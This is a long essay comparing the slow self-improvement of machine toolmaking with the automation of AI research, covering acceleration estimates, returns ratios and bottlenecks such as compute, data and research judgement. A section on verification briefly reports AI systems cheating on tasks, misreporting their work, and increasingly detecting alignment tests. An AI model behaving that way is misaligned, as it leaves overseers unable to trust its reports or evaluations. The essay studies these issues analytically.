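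*The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2021) looks further back, at the craftsmen who built and repaired watermills. It compares the mills recorded in the Domesday Book, a survey of England from 1086, with tax records of apprentices from 1710 to 1750. Across 298 districts, each extra medieval mill per 10,000 people was associated with about 0.14 more apprentices per 10,000 in millwrighting and similar trades more than 600 years later, when the average was about four.

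The old mills also predicted where the textile and iron industries were in the early eighteenth century, and Mokyr and colleagues attribute between 30 and 70 per cent of that link to the wrights. The correlation hardly changed when they allowed for terrain, climate and soil, which is evidence against the explanation that the same rivers suited mills in both periods. Few of the mills abandoned after the Black Death came back, which also suggests that terrain did not decide everything. However, Mokyr and colleagues divide both the mills and the apprentices by the district's population in 1710–50, so a small population raises both figures and could produce some of the correlation by itself.

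If the link is real, masters and apprentices kept a skill alive in the same places for centuries. That doesn't mean they improved it, and for much of that time the millwrights' work changed slowly.

### Learning from Maudslay and Ramsden

Maudslay's London workshop is the best-known case of advanced toolmaking skill passing from one person to another. Cantrell and Cookson give the dates when its most famous workers were there.

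| Engineer | Time with Maudslay | Earlier training | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Roberts | 1814–1816 | informal work in wood and metal | a planing machine in 1817 |
| Joseph Clement | about 1815–1817 | informal work in wood and metal | a planing machine, and parts for Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator |
| Joseph Whitworth | around 1826 | several employers from about the age of 18 | flat plates, standard screws and measuring machines |
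| James Nasmyth | from 1829 until after Maudslay died in 1831 | taught himself at home, in a family of artists | the steam hammer |

None of the four seems to have served a traditional seven-year apprenticeship, and none stayed with Maudslay for much more than two years. They already knew how to work metal when they arrived, so they only needed to learn what was new. This suggests that advanced skill could spread much faster than the usual length of an apprenticeship implies.

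It is uncertain how much of their success they owed to Maudslay. His workshop attracted ambitious young engineers, some of whom would probably have done well anywhere. The traditional account also relies heavily on one of them, Nasmyth, whom Smiles's *Industrial Biography* (1863) names as the main source for its life of Maudslay.

It is also unclear how much of what the young engineers learned was tacit. According to Cantrell and Cookson, they travelled from shop to shop because knowledge was advancing much faster than anyone could publish it. That explanation fits knowledge that had not yet been written down as well as skill that could not be. Many of Maudslay's best men were talented draughtsmen, so they could put at least some of what they knew on paper.

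Half a century earlier, the British government had bought know-how directly. Under the agreement printed in Ramsden's description of his dividing engine, the Commissioners of Longitude paid him £615. Of this, £300 was a reward for the invention, and the other £315 bought the engine and his promise to teach its construction and use to the commissioners and up to ten instrument makers of their choice between October 1775 and October 1777. While the engine stayed in his workshop, he also had to divide other makers' instruments on it, at three shillings for an octant and six for a brass sextant. At that rate, £615 would have paid for dividing about 2,050 sextants.

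The commissioners received a full written description and drawings, which Ramsden had to confirm on oath. They also paid for two years of lessons, which suggests they didn't expect the description to be enough. But they may have been guarding against secrecy, since a pupil in the workshop would notice if Ramsden had left something out. The Science Museum Group's *Dividing engine for making sextants and octants* says he shared the design reluctantly. Makers who didn't want to learn could pay the six shillings instead.

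### Why people still scrape machines by hand

Many machine tools have carriages that slide directly on broad metal surfaces, called box ways. Fitters scrape these by hand to match a reference surface, much as Whitworth's fitters did with flat plates. Scraping makes the surfaces flatter and lets the fitter align one part of the machine with another. It also leaves shallow hollows that hold oil.

A grinding machine can produce a flat surface much faster than hand scraping can. But Modern Machine Shop, a trade magazine, explains that castings are slightly irregular and that grinding can make the metal flex and expand, and later distort. Hand scraping removes very little metal at a time and creates little heat, and the fitter can check the fit after every pass. Computer-controlled machines still need scraping, because a carriage that sticks or rocks may not make the same error each time, so the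 computer can't reliably correct for it.

Most of the people who praise scraping also sell scraped machines. In a white paper presented in Fabricating & Metalworking's *The Case for Hand Scraping*, the machine builder Okuma argues that nothing else can replace scraping, but concedes that machine builders have largely abandoned it because of the time and skilled labour it takes. Many fast machines use linear guideways instead. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Scrape to the point* says these suit quick movements and light cuts, while box ways carry heavier loads and damp vibration better but need a master craftsman to install them. Builders who chose linear guideways avoided much of the need for scraping skill without automating it.

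Others have tried to automate scraping. In 2012 Uemura, Fujiwara and colleagues filmed a skilled worker and analysed the forces involved, as a step towards using robots. In 2023 Cui, Han and colleagues tested a scraping robot in *Design and Feasibility Test of an Automatic Scraping Robot*, and later that year they published *Design and experimental research of a novel automatic scraping machine*.

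Nikon has used a laser to reproduce a hand-scraped surface on a cast-iron plate to within less than a micrometre. The machine worked from measurements of a surface that a craftsman had scraped, so the craftsman had already decided what the surface should look like. Fitting a new machine also requires someone to work out where to remove metal from that particular casting. In September 2025 Matsuura's *Complete Guide to Hand Scraping!* still credited the traditional method for the accuracy of the firm's machines. It came with a video meant to teach even beginners to scrape effectively, so Matsuura evidently thinks video can convey part of the skill.

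### Does training set the pace?

Skill may have been the slowest part of the loop. Inventors in France had some of the key ideas before Maudslay. According to Kelly and colleagues, Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide-rest in about 1750, and a man named Senot built a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay's of 1797, but nobody in France developed either. Even Britain ran short of skilled people. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that cotton firms had taken so many of London's best clockmakers and instrument makers that hardly any were left for ordinary work. That year Boulton asked to borrow one of Rennie's men for nine days, and Rennie couldn't spare one.

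On this reading, no turn of the loop can be shorter than the time it takes to train people. If nobody can use a new method well without three years of practice, a better lathe that arrives after one year won't bring the next generation of tools much closer.

However, the number of skilled people could grow quickly. If every master trains one apprentice at a time for seven years, and each apprentice then does the same, the number of trained people doubles every seven years, ignoring deaths and retirements. The error in the best work halved more slowly, about every 15 years between Maudslay's lathe and Johansson's gauge blocks. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* (Zeev, Mokyr and van der Beek) finds that apprenticeship could supply the skilled workers that new technology required. Formal training wasn't always necessary. *Artisanal Skills, Watchmaking, and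 the Industrial Revolution* (Cummins and Ó Gráda, 2019) estimates that most Lancashire watchmakers never served a registered apprenticeship, and many probably learned from relatives. These watchmakers shaped the teeth of watch wheels by eye, without knowing the geometry.

The other reading is that machines and better organisation kept taking over skills, so that fewer people needed them. The slide-rest replaced a steady grip. Ramsden's engine let semi-skilled workers mark the scales on sextants. Boulton and Watt made up for weak craftsmen by standardising engine sizes and giving each worker a narrower job. Watchmakers also divided up their work. Before 1750, 49 per cent of the Lancashire apprentices in one database were training simply as watchmakers, but by 1780–1809 only 21 per cent were, because most of the others were learning to make a single part or tool. The Government of Japan's *AI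 in Manufacturing* (2025) describes software from the firm ARUM that writes complex machining programs in place of skilled technicians.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different people. Once engineers understand a task well enough to build a machine for it, most people who do the task need less skill, but those who build the next, more accurate machine often still need a great deal. Ramsden, for example, still had to divide the best observatory circles by hand. Building a skill into a machine can therefore make production much faster without shortening the next turn of the loop nearly as much.

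Even so, training can't fully explain how long those turns took. Maudslay's men learned the most advanced methods of their day in about two years, and the Glasgow physicists matched part of the Russian result within a year of their first visit. The main results from the ruling engines came at least 15 years apart, longer than the ten years Nikon gives for learning to scrape.

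## Effort and demand as explanations of the pace

Accuracy may have improved slowly because few customers would pay for more accurate work, or because too few people were trying to produce it. In either case, toolmakers had not necessarily reached a limit, and the loop might have been able to run much faster than it did.

### Who would pay for a better lathe?

The lathe is the clearest case of low demand slowing an invention's development. In 1718, about 80 years before Maudslay's lathe, Andrey Nartov in Russia built a lathe whose gears and lead screw moved the cutter along the work. Grace's Guide's *Early Lathes* attributes the slow development that followed partly to "limited demand rather than lack of capability". A lathe that moved its own cutter still needed an operator, so it saved money only if one person could run several lathes or the owner could hire cheaper labour. Parts such as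 piston rods would probably still have needed finishing by hand. The most sophisticated early lathes went to instrument makers, clockmakers and rich amateurs who turned ornaments for pleasure.

These machines show that the idea was available, but not that anyone could have built a full-size version for a factory. Grace's Guide also mentions that long, straight guides were hard to make before the planing machine. A clockmaker's lathe needs guides only a few inches long.

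According to Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, Joseph Brown tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s but found the market too small and made clocks instead. His firm, Brown and Sharpe, later became one of the leading American toolmakers.

One customer, the US Army, did insist on accuracy. The War of 1812 had left it with many damaged guns that it could have repaired if their parts had been interchangeable. Its ordnance officers thought uniform parts "would be worth almost any price", according to the historian David Hounshell, whom Brand quotes. The government spent more than two million dollars over about 40 years developing them. Trebat argues in *Technological Advance and the “Military-Industrial Complex” in Early America* that this spending, rather than a mass market, produced the first American machine tools for precision manufacture.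 Most of the basic machines existed by 1850, more than 20 years before the American economy outgrew Britain's.

Consumers were less demanding. By Brand's account, Singer was making a million sewing machines a year by 1886, still without interchangeable parts. So a huge market for machine-made goods didn't always create demand for accuracy.

### From rifles to cars

In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, Rosenberg (1963) describes how makers of firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and cars in turn brought American toolmakers new problems, and how the toolmakers also sold the solutions to other trades. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Hintz explains on the National Museum of American History's blog that the trades looked different but had similar mechanical problems, so someone who could mill a revolver's trigger could also mill a sewing machine's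 bobbin.

Brown's inventions show how this worked. During the Civil War, Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle factory, noticed workers making twist drills by hand and asked Brown to mechanise the job. Thomson reports that the result was the universal milling machine, which proved useful in toolrooms of all kinds. In the mid-1870s Henry Leland, who headed Brown and Sharpe's sewing-machine department, persuaded Brown that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely.

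Grinding became essential to the bicycle industry. A ball bearing works well only if its balls are hard, perfectly round and all the same size, and grinding was the only process that could make them, according to a history of grinding machines that Rosenberg quotes. Bicycle makers also shaped wheel hubs on new turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools on a rotating head. Locomotive builders then used the same lathes for crankpins. After 1900 the car industry became the toolmakers' largest customer and bought 25 to 30 per cent of their output.

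Workers also carried the methods between trades. Thomson traced 106 prominent employees of Brown and Sharpe and found that almost 70 per cent left for other firms, including makers of shoe machinery, cars and tractors.

Demand clearly influenced which problems toolmakers worked on. Rosenberg writes in *The Direction of Technological Change* that industrial countries solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, because someone first has to pose a problem and pursue it. But demand alone doesn't explain where inventions came from. Between 1900 and 1921, the four leading toolmaking states had 29 per cent of America's machinery workers but 44 per cent of its lathe patents. Thomson points out that inventors everywhere could expect similar rewards in a national market. The concentration of patents therefore suggests that experience of making machine tools also mattered.

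Weak demand also can't explain the slow progress of ruling engines, since spectroscopists wanted larger gratings for most of a century and several capable groups tried to make them. It doesn't fit the most demanding manufacturers of recent decades either. At a 1992 NIST workshop described by Swyt, companies urgently asked for more accurate standards. The machinery maker Caterpillar had spent three years unable to get NIST to certify its step gauges and was sending them to Germany. These firms were probably not typical, since NIST held the workshop to collect such requests, but they had a real demand that NIST wasn't meeting.

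### Eighteen times as many researchers

The other explanation is effort, and the best evidence on that comes from computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

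In the working version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe adding up research spending at 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the wages of skilled workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. That number grew by 6.8 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014.

These figures give an estimate of r, the returns ratio, which in a steady state is the growth rate of the technology divided by that of research effort:

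r ≈ 35 / 6.8 ≈ 5

So the number of transistors per chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors raises r to about 7, while counting only Intel, which was tiny in 1971, lowers it to 2.6.

The estimate of r also depends on how output is measured. Because transistor counts depend on area, the same growth corresponds to features shrinking by up to 17.5 per cent a year, which gives an r of up to 2.6 instead of 5. This figure is fairer to compare with machining, where accuracy is also measured as a length.

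All these estimates are above 1, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling was harder than the last, but only slightly. Other fields have much lower ratios. The values of β that Bloom and colleagues report give an r of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and between 0.1 and 0.2 for corn yields.

Even with an r of 5, progress in chips relied heavily on the growing workforce. Suppose λ is 1, so that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and β is 0.2. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, then under the Jones equation transistors per chip would have increased about 1,000-fold by 2014, and their growth rate would have fallen to less than 9 per cent a year. They actually grew at 35 per cent a year, which increased them more than three million-fold.

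### The same sum for machining

Apparently no one has made a comparable count of research effort for machine tools. The nearest substitutes are Thomson's American figures. Between about 1850 and 1920, lathe patents rose from about four a year to more than 90, and the number of machinists rose from 34,000 to 840,000. Both grew by about 4.5 per cent a year. Employment in machine-tool firms grew by about 9 per cent a year, but from only 99 people in 1850. None of these figures measures the effort that went into accuracy. Patents are a result of research, and most machinists operated machines instead of designing them.

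The table therefore combines three assumed growth rates for effort (2, 4.5 and 9 per cent a year) with three estimates of how fast accuracy improved. All these rates are continuous, like the chip figures, so Taniguchi's tenfold improvement every 20 years appears as 11.5 per cent instead of 12.

| Measure of accuracy | Growth per year | r if effort grew 2% a year | r if effort grew 4.5% a year | r if effort grew 9% a year |
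|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best work, from Maudslay's lathe to Johansson's blocks | 4.6% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Normal machining, 1930–1990 | 4% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Taniguchi's trend | 11.5% | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The results range from 0.4 to almost 6, so they don't settle whether r was above or below 1. The method also requires that accuracy and effort both grew steadily, and the record of accuracy is too patchy to show that accuracy did.

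Demand affects the estimate too, because toolmakers were not working only on accuracy. Brown and Sharpe's milling-machine patents, for example, also covered quicker setup, automatic operation and larger workpieces. This wouldn't matter if a constant share of effort went into accuracy, since r depends only on growth rates. But if customers increasingly wanted speed and automation, the effort devoted to accuracy grew more slowly than the total, and the true r is higher than the table's estimate. The true r is lower if toolmakers had growing help from outside, with useful research in steel, optics and electronics growing faster than toolmaking itself.

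### Why steady growth doesn't settle the question

The steady improvement in accuracy on Taniguchi's chart is compatible with an r of 2.6 for machining. A fully closed loop with that ratio would accelerate, but machine tools did no research, so effort grew only as fast as people trained and hired more toolmakers.

Suppose the loop in chipmaking had been closed, so that every doubling of transistors per chip immediately doubled research effort. Starting from growth of 35 per cent a year in 1971, the same equation would have reached infinity in less than four years. No real industry could grow that fast, since designing and building each new chip takes time. But the calculation shows that decades of steady growth in an open loop are no evidence that a closed loop would fail to accelerate.

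Steady growth does reveal something about the loop that actually existed. That loop could accelerate by itself only if r × φ was greater than 1, where φ is the percentage by which research effort rises when the technology improves by 1 per cent. Let s be the share of the growth in effort that better tools caused. If g_A and g_L are the growth rates of accuracy and effort, then φ × g_A = s × g_L. Since r = g_A / g_L in a steady state, this gives:

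r × φ = s

If better tools caused a third of the growth in effort, for example, the product is one third, whether r is 0.4 or 6. It reaches 1 only if better tools caused all the growth. So if accuracy improved steadily and some of the growth in effort had other causes, toolmaking was below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

Better tools must have caused some of the growth. They made sewing machines, bicycles and cars cheaper to produce, which brought in orders and paid for more toolmakers. Brown and Sharpe shipped an average of 54 machine tools a year in the 1860s and 1,861 a year in the first five years of the twentieth century, according to Thomson. But population growth, railways, wars and cheaper steel also increased demand for machines. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed.

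The tools also multiplied the labour of making goods, whereas a closed loop needs tools that multiply the labour of designing better tools. By 1826 Thomas Blanchard had set up 14 machines at the Springfield Armory that let 17 men make as many gunstocks as 75 had made before. Brand also quotes John Hall's boast that one boy with his machines could do more work than ten men with files. These machines replaced gunmakers, but someone like Blanchard or Hall still had to design the next machine, and the number of such people did not double each time lathes became twice as accurate.

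Cunningham and colleagues separate two kinds of feedback in their model of AI. Existing technology makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it also does some of the research. Toolmaking had the first kind but very little of the second, so its record is mainly evidence about loops in which the product contributes little to research effort. In a note on the same model, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls the strength of the link from AI to research effort the most uncertain relationship in the model.

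## What limits AI research automation now

Unlike a lathe, an AI system can do some of the work of designing its successor. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published figures on how much of its work AI does. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

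These figures don't show how much faster the research went. Some of the code may be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. The 26 per cent figure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is not fully independent.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways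 of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this means that without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

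A change in training methods, the wider use of reinforcement learning, could also explain the speed-up. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, roughly when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, a pseudonymous blogger points out that OpenAI's models produced most of that acceleration. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same method later. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI assistance has since become the main cause.

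OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

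But the old rate was unusually slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, much of the sevenfold acceleration is catching up, and the rate should fall once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

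### Nine per cent when fifteen is needed

A doubling in pace doesn't show that the loop can keep accelerating by itself, because AI companies are still adding staff and chips. With those inputs fixed, the loop would accelerate only if r × φ exceeded 1, where r is the returns ratio. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this product from published data. They take r to be about 1 because research inputs have roughly tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level.

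On their figures, doubling that efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. With an r of 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort for each point.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Early coding agents had no clearly established benefit, but by 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

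Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work, while research also needs computing power. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, so the newest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that, with full automation and no other bottlenecks, those values would make progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, because the calculation assumes full automation, when a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort and φ is 1. Today φ is lower. The table multiplies each r by three values of φ.

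| Returns ratio r | Productivity doubled over the 16 points (φ ≈ 0.28) | Productivity rose fourfold (φ ≈ 0.56) | Full automation (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.07 | 1.9 |

The loop is below the threshold today in every case except the most favourable, which combines the highest r with a productivity figure that is probably too high. After full automation, the loop would accelerate with either of Ho and Whitfill's values.

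The largest gap in the data is how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI models as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calibration assumes. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, r is now below 1.

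### What a computer can check

Toolmakers could not improve what they could not measure. AI research has excellent gauges for some kinds of work and poor ones for others.

Mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, have perhaps the most reliable check of all, because the computer accepts a proof only if every step follows. Rebuilt software is also fairly easy to check, because an engineer can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent AI successes of both kinds. AI produced a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of quantum computers. It also helped translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks.

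Automatic checking lets a model make thousands of attempts and keep only the ones that pass. Reinforcement learning can also use those results to train a better model.

Some results in AI research are easy to check. A computer can time code and confirm that a faster version gives the same answers. It's harder to tell whether a new model design is good, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with the parts of research that are easy to verify.

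This could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI researchers make one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no computing power, the total would only fall to 50, so training could never become more than twice as efficient without progress on the other process. Some processes also have a limit of their own. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

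Even where an automatic test exists, passing it may not mean the work is good. One of METR's *Notes* from March 2026 looked at code that AI agents had written for a common software benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The tests checked whether the code worked on the test cases, but the maintainers had other requirements too. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so a researcher who relies on a flawed test may select the models best at exploiting it.

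A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, a problem toolmakers never had when measuring the length of a steel rod. Another METR note, from November 2026, compared 19 tests of whether models behave as their developers intend with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looked fake.

Pretraining loss is a more repeatable measure, and OpenAI has proposed using it to set shared limits on AI development. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on loss would encourage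 companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss suddenly began falling faster in 2026 while two capability indexes stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer answers. Until someone settles this, the answer to whether AI progress sped up sharply in 2026 depends partly on which measure one trusts.

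### Chips, experiments and data

Testing a new idea about training usually requires training a model, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If AI suddenly gave a company a million more researchers, they would all have to share the same chips.

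How far this would hold them back depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this by looking at how AI companies' use of researchers and computing power varied with the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive. The answer may depend on how large experiments have to be.

Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments, each 1 per cent the size of its largest training run. If its largest runs become ten times as big and the experiments have to grow with them, the same computing power is enough for only ten. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from limited data that in this case better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments remain just as informative, the company can still run 100, and the limit is much weaker. Researchers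 can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but it is unclear how far this will work for new ideas.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to have their full effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in pretraining algorithms made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year and the largest models about 2.5 times as efficient. They illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100 and efficiency rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If efficiency then doubles again, capability stays at 10,000 until compute increases too.

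New chips have so far remained available. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45 per cent of that growth, and better hardware and higher spending account for the rest. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, the highest estimate they mention for training, its share rises to nearly 60 per cent.

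Revenue from AI helps pay for the chips, but investors still provide most of the money. Local opposition can also hinder data-centre construction. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Data is another input that the loop doesn't fully supply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public data and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by current standards, so these gains may differ for frontier models.

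If the pattern does hold for large models, much depends on whether AI can produce better data. AI can filter out poor text, but Cunningham and colleagues think this gives a one-time boost. The supply of internet text may grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice material because a computer can check the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment.

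According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating over the next year. This is good evidence that computing power and data are not yet slowing the loop at one leading company. But the finding covers only the next year, when Anthropic will presumably keep buying chips, so it doesn't show how fast the loop could run with a fixed number of chips.

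### Research judgement

As AI writes more of the code, people spend more of their time deciding what to write and whether the result is good. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a task takes eight hours of writing and two of review, writing the code ten times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to 2.8. Even instant writing would leave the two hours of review, so the task could go at most five times as fast until AI could do the reviewing too.

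For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what might hold back automation. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two said the bottleneck was specifically telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

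One interviewee, a PhD student, argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Models tend to learn what is typical in their training data, which prepares them poorly to recognise the exceptions. Even experts with decades of experience find this difficult. If the student is right, research judgement resembles the tacit skill of a master toolmaker, except that even expert researchers are often wrong.

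Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but they may also have joined those companies because they already believed in rapid progress.

Later evidence suggests models are getting better at small research decisions. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, a result Cunningham and colleagues describe as Claude beating the human 64 per cent of the time. Good research involves many such choices, so this is a real advance on a skill the interviewees expected to be hard.

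Choosing the next step is easier to evaluate than choosing what to study for the next two years, though. A company can try two possible next steps and see which works better, but it can't run two versions of a whole research programme each time it wants to train a model's judgement. The evidence on larger projects is mixed. An automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, but GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

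### How long one turn takes

The generation time depends on which part of the AI system is changing.

| What changes | Length of one turn | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and the software around a model | very short, since researchers can use the change almost immediately | testing the change |
| A newly trained model | about three to four months for the largest training runs, and five to six months between two recent OpenAI models | mostly the training run |
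| Chips and data centres | years | manufacturing and construction |

The figures for new models come from gw and rely on outside estimates, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly says that training runs can take three months or more. Companies can start using a new model in their own research before they release it, so preparing a release doesn't have to slow the loop.

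Suppose algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year and a company trains a new model every six months. Each model is then about 1.7 times as efficient to train as the last. If the company instead trained a new model every three months, fitting ten years of this progress into one year would require each model to be about 16 times as efficient to train as the one before.

Progress is predicted to become ten times as fast within 1.5 years, which leaves time for only about three turns of the loop at the present interval of five to six months. Under the Jones equation, with an r of 1.9 and no duplication of effort between researchers, efficiency has to rise about 130-fold to produce that speed-up. Each turn would therefore have to raise efficiency about fivefold, compared with 1.7-fold recently.

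Some of that improvement could come between pretraining runs. Companies can give an existing model better tools or more reinforcement learning without repeating its pretraining, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of capability sooner. Nobody has yet shown how far these shorter cycles can substitute for a new pretraining run.

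## The argument from toolmaking to AI, premise by premise

The history of toolmaking suggests an argument for expecting AI progress to speed up slowly:

1. Toolmaking was a self-improving loop.
2. It did not accelerate on its own.
3. Measurement, materials and skill held it back.
4. AI research faces limits of the same kind.
5. So AI research will also speed up gradually.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true. The conclusion contradicts I. J. Good, who thought that machines able to design better machines would certainly cause an intelligence explosion.

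### Hanson's UberTool

The economist Robin Hanson raised the question in terms of tools in November 2008, in an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Tools can aid each other in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, they may all improve very quickly for a while. Hanson thought such bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

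Hanson then imagined a firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve each other. It keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own tool developers more productive. Eventually its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

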